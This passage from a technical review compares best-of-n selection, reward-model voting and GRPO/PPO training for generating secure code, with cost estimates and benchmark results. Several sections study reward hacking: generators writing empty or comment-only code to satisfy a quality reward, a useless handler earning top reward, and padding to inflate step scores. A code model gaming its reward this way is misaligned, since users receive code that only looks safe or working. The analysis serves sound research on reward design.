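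Claude Opus 5.5's CWEval score rises at first, drops from four calls to eight, and then jumps to 86.29 at 16. Kadam ran everything three times, and the drop appeared in every run, though in one it was less than a point. The average drop of 3.7 points is within the margin of about 5.5, and different choices on four or five of the 119 tasks would produce it. The jump exceeds the margin, and the lowest score at 16 calls was well above the highest at eight. Each budget used a fresh pool of candidates, and the ranker had no security tests to use, so small changes in its choices could move the score either way.

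With 16 calls, Opus was the only generator that clearly improved on its single-call CWEval score. Gemma 31B, using the same ranker and number of calls, scored 8.7 points below its four-call peak, a drop that also exceeded its margin of error. These curves do not show at what pool size selection by a learned score would start to lower performance. SecCodePRM makes different errors from an analyser, and its published results use only one pool size for each benchmark.

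### When reward models do worse than a vote

In *Fixing the Broken Compass* (ICLR 2026), Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) studied learned reward models under growing selection pressure. They used mathematics, where a natural alternative to a reward model is a *majority vote*, which returns the most common final answer among the samples.

They sorted questions by how often the generator was right in ten attempts, then drew 32 new answers to each. Best-of-n beat the vote on hard questions but lost to it on easy ones. Most answers to an easy question are already correct, so the vote rarely fails, but a reward model can still pick a wrong answer. Even when best-of-n loses to the vote, it can still beat a single attempt. With Qwen2.5-3B on one set of competition problems, a single attempt was right 46% of the time, the vote 64%, and best-of-n 65% or 61% depending on the reward model.

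As $n$ grew, the reward models replaced a correct choice with a wrong one more often than the vote did. Most of the highest-scoring wrong answers were rare, shared by fewer than five samples. Li and colleagues suggest that reward models learn from a narrow range of answers and misjudge the unusual ones that only a large pool contains. This matches the mechanism in the unsubscribe example. However, accuracy levelled off rather than falling, so switches from wrong choices to correct ones must have roughly offset the new mistakes.

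More varied samples had a similar effect. Best-of-n got worse as the temperature rose, while the vote and the share of questions with at least one correct answer stayed stable until the temperature was very high. A system that raises the temperature to find a rare safe program may therefore make its reward model less reliable. In tree search, five candidates per step worked better than larger numbers.

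Li and colleagues' remedy adds up the scores of all samples with the same final answer, so one overrated sample cannot determine the result by itself. It also stops early when the samples agree. With Llama-3.1-8B, it raised accuracy on the competition problems to 67%, compared with 62% for the best alternative.

This would be hard to apply to security. Grouping programs by their output on ordinary inputs would put the safe and the vulnerable unsubscribe handler in the same group. Grouping them by how they build the query would separate them, but frequency is then poor evidence of safety, because a generator can repeat one insecure idiom in most of its programs, whereas wrong answers to a maths question tend to differ from one another. If eight vulnerable handlers score 0.3 each and two safe ones score 0.9 each, the vulnerable group has the higher total, 2.4 to 1.8.

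### Giving the reward model more computation

Extra computation can also go to scoring. In *Aletheia*, Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) trained code verifiers to generate written reasoning before selecting the correct program from a list. The verifiers assess only correctness, not security. At inference time, the researchers sampled up to eight verdicts per list and took the most common one.

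The gains from voting were modest, and verifiers trained without long reasoning hardly improved. A version trained only on correct verdicts did worse with eight votes than the full version did with one. Voting cancels errors that vary between attempts, but not errors the verifier makes every time. In the pass/fail formula, voting therefore lowers $b$ only to the extent that missed flaws are random.

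Better training made a larger difference. Venkatkrishna and colleagues had 21 verifiers each choose among 16 programs from a 7-billion-parameter generator for each of 1,055 contest problems. Choosing at random solved 15.63% of the problems, and choosing by running the programs against the tests solved 26.16%. The verifiers' choices solved between 16.59% and 24.83%, so the best verifier achieved 87% of the possible gain over random choice and the worst achieved 9%.

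Even the best verifiers had trouble with near misses. A verifier with 14 billion parameters and the longest reasoning found the correct program in 88% of lists whose wrong programs failed at least half of the tests, but in only 67% of lists whose wrong programs passed 70% to 90% of them. A larger pool contains more near misses, and vulnerable programs are often near misses too.

### What the remedies need and what they achieved

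A gate of functional tests protects most directly against useless programs, by rejecting any program that fails the tests before the reward model chooses. If a gate caught nine in ten of the do-nothing handlers, best-of-64 would return a good program 94% of the time instead of 53%. The reward model would still choose one of the remaining tenth whenever the pool contained one. *T1* (2025) proves that when a generator has two equally likely outputs, a verifier that rejects the wrong one more often makes best-of-n more accurate for every $n$ of two or more.

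A test gate must be strict to help much. *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026) used test gates to choose programs for training a generator, which is a different task from choosing one to return. Drawing four times as many candidates improved the trained generator by 1.6 points with a strict gate and by a statistically negligible 0.3 points with a partial one. Kadam's ranker was already using public examples as a gate when the Gemma models lost correctness. A repair loop that accepted a revision only if it passed those examples and reduced the analysers' findings lost even more correctness. With Gemma 31B and 16 calls, its HumanEval+ score fell from 96.06% to 83.01%. Functional tests also do not help with missed vulnerabilities.

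For those, a system can require approval from a second scorer. If two reward models each have $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.4$ and their errors are independent, 81% of secure programs and 16% of vulnerable ones pass both models. This raises the ceiling from 69% to 84%. The system needs more samples because fewer programs pass, but here the extra samples help. If both models miss the same flaws, the ceiling stays at 69%.

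Independence is hard to achieve. SecCodePRM got some of its training labels from CodeQL, an obvious partner for it, so the two are not fully independent. A 2024 paper by Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues, which Venkatkrishna and colleagues cite, concludes that ensembles of reward models "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Human review is more independent but much slower. In one user study that Kadam cites, reviewers rejected 55% of the revisions that had satisfied CodeQL.

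Stopping at a moderate $n$ saves computation and needs no second model. Another option is to not always choose the candidate with the top score. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) describes theoretical work in which best-of-n can fail to improve with more samples. In that work, a form of rejection sampling, which accepts or rejects candidates instead of taking the maximum, reduces the problem.

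The right $n$ depends on the generator. On CWEval, the best of Kadam's four budgets was 16 calls for Claude Opus 5.5 and gpt-oss-120b, eight for Gemma 26B and four for Gemma 31B. Most differences between neighbouring budgets were within the margin of error, so 119 tasks are too few to choose $n$ precisely. To do that, a team would need a larger set of its own tasks with functional and security tests, and would have to measure again after changing the generator or the reward model.

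## Cost and results compared with reinforcement learning on full rollouts

Best-of-n uses extra compute on every request, while reinforcement learning uses a lot of compute once, during training. Which method uses less in total depends on how many requests the trained generator serves before someone replaces it. It is harder to say which produces safer code, because nobody has compared the two with the same reward model.

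### One update of GRPO

The team behind SecCoderX trained its generators with *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning for language models. For one coding task, an update works like this:

1. The generator writes a group of $G$ complete programs.
2. A reward function gives each program $i$ a score $R_i$.
3. The algorithm compares each score with the rest of the group:

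$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

4. It changes the weights so that the tokens of programs with a positive $A_i$ become more probable and those of programs with a negative $A_i$ less probable.

For example, if three of eight versions of the unsubscribe handler use the placeholder and score 1, and the other five join strings and score 0, the mean score is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.48. Each safe program therefore gets an advantage of 1.29, and each vulnerable one gets −0.77. Every token in a program gets that program's advantage.

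To keep a single group from changing the generator too much, the algorithm limits the effect of each token. Let $\rho$ be the token's new probability divided by its old one. The update tries to increase

$$\min\big(\rho A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

where "clip" keeps $\rho$ within the stated range. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the algorithm gains nothing from raising a good token's probability by more than 20% in one update. Many versions also subtract a Kullback–Leibler penalty for moving away from the original generator, like the one in token-level guidance.

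If all eight handlers open the database in the same way, the increases and decreases in that line's probability nearly cancel, because three times 1.29 roughly equals five times 0.77. They do not cancel for the query line, which differs between the safe and vulnerable programs, or for accidental differences. If two of the three safe handlers happen to call their variable `addr`, for example, the update also makes that name more likely. Only further groups in which the name and the placeholder occur separately can correct this.

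In GRPO, when all the programs in a group get the same score, every advantage is zero and the generator learns nothing from that group. This happens in about 3% of groups of eight if the generator writes safe code 35% of the time, but in 66% if it writes safe code 5% of the time. GRPO is therefore slow to correct the flaws that the generator almost always introduces.

### What happens as programs get longer

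Suppose each step of a program has an independent 2% chance of being vulnerable, and the score is 1 only if every step is secure. The table compares programs of 14 steps, the average for SVEN's test functions, with programs of 115 steps, the average for PreciseBugs.

| | 14 steps | 115 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Secure programs | 75% | 10% |
| Groups of eight in which all scores are equal | 10% | 44% |
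| Harmless steps in an average vulnerable program | 13 | 112 |

In the longer program, a bad score lowers the probability of about 112 safe steps along with two or three flawed ones. A safe step in that program gets a good score only 10% of the time, because at least one of the other 114 steps is usually flawed.

The computation for each group also grows with program length. At 60 tokens per step, a group of eight programs takes 6,720 tokens if each program has 14 steps and 55,200 if each has 115. After allowing for groups that provide no training signal, each useful group takes about 7,500 tokens at 14 steps and 98,000 at 115. A program about eight times as long therefore needs about 13 times as many tokens per useful group.

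A reward model with graded scores would waste fewer groups, but it would still give each program only one score. Kadam cites an analysis which found that GRPO also artificially lengthens answers, especially wrong ones. One cause is that the original version of GRPO averages over the tokens in each answer, so a failed 600-token program gets half the penalty per token of a failed 300-token program.

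### The break-even number of requests

Let $C$ be the cost of training and $c$ the extra cost of guidance per request. If both routes give equally good code, training becomes cheaper after

$$Q = \frac{C}{c}$$

requests. Both routes need a reward model, so the cost of training that model cancels out.

In this example, the generator and the reward model have 7 billion parameters each, and each program is 300 tokens long. One unit of computation is the amount needed to run either model over one token, whether the model writes the token or reads it. Each training token takes about five units: one to write it, one to score it and about three to calculate how to change the weights.

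SecCoderX has 24,000 training prompts. If we assume eight programs per prompt and one pass through the set, a generator would write 57.6 million tokens, and training would take 288 million units.

Best-of-10 writes nine extra programs (2,700 tokens) and scores all ten (3,000 tokens), so it adds 5,700 units per request. The break-even point is 288,000,000 / 5,700, or about 50,500 requests. Other kinds of guidance give very different answers:

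| Guidance | Extra units per request | Break-even requests |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling only the steps that get an alert | 348 | 828,000 |
| Best-of-4 | 2,100 | 137,000 |
| Best-of-10 | 5,700 | 50,500 |
| Best-of-20 | 11,700 | 24,600 |
| Step-level search, five steps, ten candidates each | 11,700 | 24,600 |

The first row uses the estimate of 1.08 candidates per step for a rollback system and assumes the reward model's results for the prefix are stored. The last row assumes they are not stored, so the reward model has to process the whole prefix again for every candidate.

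Program length has less influence on this comparison than one might expect. If $M$ is the number of training prompts, $G$ the group size and $L$ the program length, the break-even point for best-of-n is

$$Q = \frac{5MGL}{(n-1)L + nL} = \frac{5MG}{2n-1}$$

Longer programs increase the compute for each request and for training by the same factor, so length cancels out of the comparison. The argument that full rollouts take too much compute for large programs is therefore an incomplete case for guidance, because best-of-n also writes full programs. Length favours guidance only if training on longer programs needs more prompts or larger groups, as the weaker signal in the 115-step example suggests it would.

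The amount of computation is also only a rough guide to price. Models read text much faster than they write it, so scoring costs less than the table implies. SecCoderX's reward model, however, writes out its reasoning, which raises the cost of scoring.

In real projects, $C$ also includes discarded runs. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) reports metered compute time for small experiments in mathematics. Three GRPO runs took between 15.5 and 27.1 hours each on an H100, a graphics processor for data centres. The study also fine-tuned the model on its own correct answers. The two listed fine-tuning runs with the chosen settings took 7.0 and 21.3 hours, and trying eight other settings took another 22.1 and 30.1 hours. The total of 252.7 hours also included evaluations, discarded runs and a failed GRPO attempt.

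### Delay, memory and replacement

A trained generator responds as quickly as before and can show its code as it writes. With enough hardware to run candidates in parallel, the delay for best-of-n is mostly the time needed to generate the longest program plus one round of scoring. But the system cannot show any code until it has chosen a program, which makes a coding assistant feel slower than the total time suggests. Step-level search can show each block of code as soon as that block is chosen.

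A reward model with 7 billion parameters takes about 14 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per parameter. Running it alongside a generator of the same size doubles the memory needed for weights for as long as the service runs. Training needs much more memory because it also stores gradients and the optimiser's running averages, but only until the run ends.

Replacing the generator restarts the count towards $Q$. A team that makes 500 requests a day and changes generators every three months makes about 45,000 requests per generator. In the example, that would be enough to recover the cost of training relative to best-of-20, but not relative to best-of-10. With guidance, the team can keep its reward model, provided the scores do not depend too much on the old generator.

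When new kinds of attack appear, both approaches require collecting examples and retraining the reward model. This is enough to update the guidance system, but the reinforcement learning approach also requires another round of training for the code generator.

### What the reward must include

Training that rewards only security or tidiness can lead a generator to produce useless code. REAL trains generators with automated checks for security and maintainability. Kadam, who reviewed it, reports that a reward for code quality alone led the generator to write empty code or only comments. REAL's final method therefore combines the quality reward with one for correctness.

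Over-optimisation in best-of-$n$ can make a rare program at most $n$ times as likely. Training has no such limit because each update builds on the last. If 1% of handlers start out empty and each update raises the odds of an empty handler by 20%, about half will be empty after 25 updates.

Wu and colleagues, who built SecCoderX, guard against this without running any tests. For each training prompt, they keep one program that the generator wrote before training and reward new programs for resembling it. The full reward is

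$$R = r_{\text{format}} + r_{\text{sec}} + r_{\text{len}} + r_{\text{sec}} \cdot r_{\text{len}}\,(1 + r_{\text{tree}})$$

The first term is 1 if the answer has the right formatting. The security term $r_{\text{sec}}$ is 2 if the reward model finds no vulnerability and 0 otherwise. The length term is 1 if the program's line count is between 30% below and 50% above the original's, −0.5 if it is 30% to 50% below, and −2 otherwise. The term $r_{\text{tree}}$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how similar the two programs' syntax trees are, ignoring variable names.

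Four versions of the unsubscribe handler show the effect. The original joins strings, and the similarity values are guesses:

| New program | $r_{\text{sec}}$ | $r_{\text{len}}$ | $r_{\text{tree}}$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the placeholder | 2 | 1 | 0.9 | 7.8 |
| Joins strings, as before | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Only reads the address | 2 | −2 | 0.3 | −4.2 |
| Searches for `NULL` and deletes nobody | 2 | 1 | 0.9 | 7.8 |

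The nearly empty handler scores well below the vulnerable one, so training pushes the generator away from it. The last handler is just as useless but gets the top reward because it looks like the original. The reward penalizes visibly missing code, but only a functional test would show that the address is still in the database.

### SecCoderX's results

Wu and colleagues tested the trained generators on CWEval and on CyberSecEval, a larger security benchmark. They gave each safe program its functional score, between 0 and 1, gave each unsafe program 0, and averaged the results. On CWEval the functional score is the share of tests passed, so a safe program that passes half its tests earns 0.5, whereas func-sec@1 would give it 0. CyberSecEval has no functional tests, so another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged functionality there.

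| Generator | Joint score, CWEval | Joint score, CyberSecEval | Functional score, CWEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 18.96 → 18.07 | 20.96 → 25.81 | 42.49 → 44.87 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 30.39 → 34.31 | 26.49 → 29.50 | 59.12 → 56.53 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 32.91 → 34.31 | 31.98 → 37.32 | 60.17 → 56.09 |

The reported improvement of about 10% is relative. The joint score, averaged over both benchmarks, rose by 2.0 to 3.5 points. On CWEval, the only one of the two that runs the code, CodeLlama's score fell and the 7B Qwen model's rose by 1.4 points, equivalent to fewer than two of the 119 tasks.

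The claim that training preserved functionality is only partly right. Both Qwen models lost between 2.5 and just over 4 points of functionality on CWEval, but they did slightly better than before on ordinary programming tasks. The 7B model's HumanEval+ pass rate, for example, rose from 79.88% to 82.74%. Older training methods did far worse, so even a small gain is an advance. SafeCoder, which fine-tunes on examples of secure code, lowered the 7B model's average joint score from 32.45 to 20.15.

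Wu and colleagues also removed parts of the reward to measure their effects. Removing the security term lowered the joint score by 2.6 points from 35.82, but left it 0.8 above the untrained model's. Part of the gain therefore came from something other than the security signal, or from chance. Removing the syntax-tree term lowered the functional score by 5.6 points, which is consistent with the term's purpose of keeping the program's logic intact. The joint score rose by 0.5 because more of the programs were safe, but a difference that small is probably noise, so it is unclear whether the term is worth including.

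### Rewards for individual tokens

SRCode is meant to avoid giving a whole program a single score. In *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards*, Quan, Li and colleagues (2026) first fine-tune a generator to find and repair vulnerabilities, using examples from their PrimeVul+ dataset. They then use PPO, a predecessor of GRPO, to train it to generate secure code.

GRPO uses the group's mean for comparison, while PPO trains a second network to predict the reward still to come from each prefix. This prediction is a value score, as described earlier, for the training reward. A token's advantage depends on its immediate reward plus the change in predicted value, much like a progress score.

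After the generator finishes a program, a teacher model picks out the tokens that make it secure and collects them in a set $T$. The teacher also checks the program for vulnerabilities. In a program of $L$ tokens, token $t_j$ then gets

$$r(t_j) = r_{\text{orig}}(t_j) + \alpha\,[t_j \in T] + \frac{r_{\text{global}}}{L}\,[\text{program is vulnerable}]$$

Each bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The first term is the ordinary reward, $\alpha$ is a fixed bonus, and $r_{\text{global}}$ is a negative number that depends on the number and severity of the flaws.

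Only the bonus varies by token. The penalty is the same throughout the program, so if $r_{\text{global}}$ is −3, each token in a 150-token unsubscribe handler gets −0.02, whether it builds the query or opens the database. The formula gives the bonus to any token in the set $T$, regardless of its position. If it is applied literally, once the question mark is in $T$, it gets the bonus in every string and comment. An implementation could avoid this by recording positions.

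The results below are for the 7B version of Qwen2.5-Coder. The first two columns give func-sec@1 on parts of CWEval, and the last two give security scores on other benchmarks.

| Training | C and C++ | Python | CodeLMSec | CyberSecEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9 | 45.0 | 75.9 | 61.9 |
| Fine-tuning on PrimeVul+ only | 32.7 | 47.8 | 86.0 | 70.3 |
| Ordinary PPO | 26.9 | 45.8 | 84.5 | 65.8 |
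| SRCode | 38.5 | 54.2 | 88.7 | 74.8 |

SRCode beats ordinary PPO everywhere, by 11.6 points on C and C++, but it is less clear how much of this gain comes from the token-level rewards. Ordinary PPO did worse than fine-tuning alone in every column, so it either started without the fine-tuning or undid some of its benefit. If it started without fine-tuning, the comparison measures both stages of SRCode together. The reinforcement-learning stage adds 5.8 points on C and C++ over the fine-tuned model.

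The number of tasks is again small. The C and C++ percentages are consistent with 52 tasks, of which 15 were solved before training, 17 after fine-tuning and 20 with SRCode. The Python percentages aren't consistent with a single total. For example, they match 9 of 20 before training and 13 of 24 afterwards, so some programs may be missing from the count, or the figures may be averages over several runs.

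SafeCoder raised the untrained model's CodeLMSec score from 75.9 to 87.2 but lowered its func-sec@1 on C and C++ from 28.9 to 19.2. Wu and colleagues independently found the same loss. Training can make a generator score much higher on safety while it writes fewer programs that are both safe and usable.

### Could scores for prefixes make training cheaper?

A process reward model could help training even if nobody used it at inference time. Yu and colleagues argue that SecCodePRM's immediate scores for unfinished code would significantly reduce the cost of reinforcement learning. They report results for detecting flaws in complete and partial code and for choosing among generated programs. None of these tasks involves training a generator, so the saving is a prediction. SRCode doesn't test it either, because its teacher model needs the finished program.

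Stopping a rollout as soon as the reward model finds a flaw could save tokens. Yu and colleagues found that flaws are typically complete about 60% of the way through a program, so stopping there would save about 40% of a vulnerable rollout. If half of all rollouts are vulnerable, perfect detection would save 20% of the tokens. SecCodePRM found 56% of the vulnerable steps on SVEN, which would reduce the saving to about 11%. Its false alarms would also cut off roughly 45% of secure 14-step programs and train the generator to avoid the good code in them.

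The other possibility is that scores for single steps show which step was at fault, so the generator learns from fewer rollouts. This seems more promising, but the way the scores enter the reward matters. Suppose the four blocks of the unsubscribe handler score 0.9, 0.8, −0.6 and −0.4:

| Reward for the program | As written | With one harmless block added, scoring 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the scores | 0.7 | 1.6 |
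| Sum of the changes between steps | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Lowest score minus first score | −1.5 | −1.5 |

If the reward is the sum of the step scores, the generator can earn more by padding the program. Rewarding the change in score from each step to the next means that extra blocks alone earn nothing, because the changes add up to the last score minus the first. This works for a value score, because a vulnerable program ends with a low value. It can fail for a flaw score, which can recover in the next harmless block and cancel the penalty. Penalising a step only when its score is the lowest so far in the program avoids both problems and assigns the penalty to the third block. The generator would still need a separate reward for working code.

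Dai and colleagues used line-by-line scores from a process reward model in reinforcement learning, but for functional correctness rather than security. Labelling the training data for such a model can itself take a lot of compute. Their method samples up to 20 completions for each prefix it tests, so a binary search over 32 lines could take 100 completions to label one program, compared with eight programs for a GRPO group. SecCodePRM takes its labels from existing fixes and analysers, which requires far less compute.

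### Can choosing among programs replace training?

Three of the studies used a 7B version of Qwen2.5-Coder and measured function and security together on CWEval:

| Method | Programs written per request | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecCodePRM, best-of-20 | 20 | 32.65 | 42.86 |
| SecCoderX | 1 | 32.91 | 34.31 |
| SRCode, C and C++ tasks | 1 | 28.9 | 38.5 |
| SRCode, Python tasks | 1 | 45.0 | 54.2 |

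Choosing among 20 programs with SecCodePRM produced about the same gain as SRCode's training and a far larger gain than SecCoderX's. The comparison is rough because SecCoderX's score gives partial credit, SRCode's covers only three of the five languages, and SecCodePRM's starting point is an average over random choices. Still, the figures suggest that a well-trained generator can achieve a similar gain with one program per request. In the cost example, the training would break even after about 25,000 requests.

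Kadam's comparison is more controlled, though it uses static analysers instead of a learned reward model. He trained the two Gemma 4 models with GRPO, rewarding programs that passed the tests and had no analyser findings. He applied the same best-of-4 procedure to the trained and untrained models at inference time.

| Model and method | CWEval func-sec@1 | BaxBench, works and secure | Solutions with a security finding |
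|---|---|---|---|
| 31B, one program | 49.48 | 32.97 | 44.77 |
| 31B, best-of-4 | 55.42 | 40.11 | 35.62 |
| 31B, trained, best-of-4 | 56.24 | 38.18 | 27.66 |
| 26B, one program | 47.28 | 30.17 | 48.67 |
| 26B, best-of-4 | 50.38 | 37.06 | 38.28 |
| 26B, trained, best-of-4 | 53.21 | 38.51 | 28.89 |

BaxBench tests the security of complete back-end programs by attacking them. The last column comes from PythonSecurityEval, a set of 470 prompts. An analyser checks the code generated from these prompts for security problems.

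Training reduced the share of solutions with a security finding by a further 8 and 9 points, well beyond the margins of error. It made no clear difference on the benchmarks that run or attack the code. The 31B model gained 0.8 points on CWEval (margin of error 7.4) and lost 1.9 on BaxBench (margin of error 3.8). The generators had learned to write code that the analysers flag less often, but these benchmarks don't show that the code had become harder to exploit.

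Without best-of-n, the trained 26B model scored 47.43 on CWEval, nearly the same as the untrained model's 47.28, so training did not replace sampling there. Kadam also ran ten published training techniques on the 31B model. On all their target measures, seven beat a single program from the untrained model, three beat best-of-2, and none beat best-of-n with about four calls.

Training had mixed effects on ordinary correctness. On HumanEval+, the 31B model scored 88.34% after training with best-of-4, down from 96.06% for a single program from the untrained model. The 26B model rose from 89.16% to 92.85%. The 31B model showed no loss on contest problems that postdate the models' training, which suggests that its drop is specific to HumanEval+.

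Training both models with three techniques, including GRPO, took 634 GPU-hours and cost $2,232. An equal share for one model and one technique would be $372, though reinforcement learning probably cost more than that because it has to generate new programs. In Kadam's largest set of experiments with the 31B model, each generated program or similar call cost about $0.00034, so the three extra programs in best-of-4 cost about a tenth of a cent per request. At those prices, $372 would pay for the extra programs for around 370,000 requests.

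That figure assumes equal quality, and the 26B results suggest otherwise. Let $v$ be the value of getting a safe, working program instead of a bad one, and let $\Delta_I$ and $\Delta_T$ be the improvements in func-sec@1 from guidance and from training. The break-even number becomes

$$Q = \frac{C}{c - v\,(\Delta_I - \Delta_T)}$$

With one program per request, the trained 26B model scored 2.95 points below best-of-4. If a good program is worth more than about 3.4 cents, the denominator is zero or negative at similar prices, and training alone never recovers its cost. The 2.95-point gap is within the margin of error, so it doesn't prove that best-of-4 is better. But computing costs for short programs are so low that even a small difference in quality outweighs them.

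### Using both

A team can train the generator and still choose among several of its programs. Whether choosing adds anything depends on where the scores used for training and for choosing come from.

In the earlier example of a pass/fail reward model, best-of-n could not raise the security rate above 69%. Ideal reinforcement learning with a Kullback–Leibler penalty has the same limit. It multiplies the probability of every passing program by the same factor, as token-level guidance does for tokens of equal value. The share of secure code among passing programs therefore does not change.

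Running best-of-n afterwards with the same reward model cannot raise that figure, because it cannot distinguish the remaining flaws from safe code. A second reward model with independent errors could detect some of those flaws.

Kadam's trained models are close to the first case, because analyser findings and tests determined both the training reward and the final choice. Adding training to best-of-4 gave small gains on CWEval, as expected from this reasoning. Real training can do better or worse than the ideal. The model may carry a safe habit from one task to another, or it may learn to write programs that exploit the reward model's mistakes.

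Evidence on functional correctness suggests that one reward model can serve in both roles. Zhu and colleagues used CodeScaler as the reward for GRPO and, in separate experiments, for best-of-n. GRPO training with CodeScaler raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average pass rate on four programming benchmarks from 24.96% to 38.56%, slightly above the 37.01% it reached with real unit tests as the reward. With two other reward models, it reached only 29.33% and 33.19%. On a larger set of problems, training with the weaker of these two eventually collapsed, and the researchers had to use an earlier version of the generator.

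To prevent the generator from exploiting the reward model, Zhu and colleagues first check each program's syntax and give invalid code a reward of zero. Valid code with a raw score of $z$ gets a reward of $\ln(1 + e^{z})$, which is always positive, so invalid code always scores lower than valid code. This would not be enough for security, because an empty handler would pass the syntax check.

Rollouts from reinforcement learning can also be reused to train a reward model. Zhu and colleagues trained CodeScaler on programs that a generator had written during an earlier GRPO run with unit tests. A security team could do the same if it had security tests or reliable analysers to label the rollouts. The reward model would then learn from the generator's own mistakes, but it would also miss the vulnerabilities that the tests or analysers missed.
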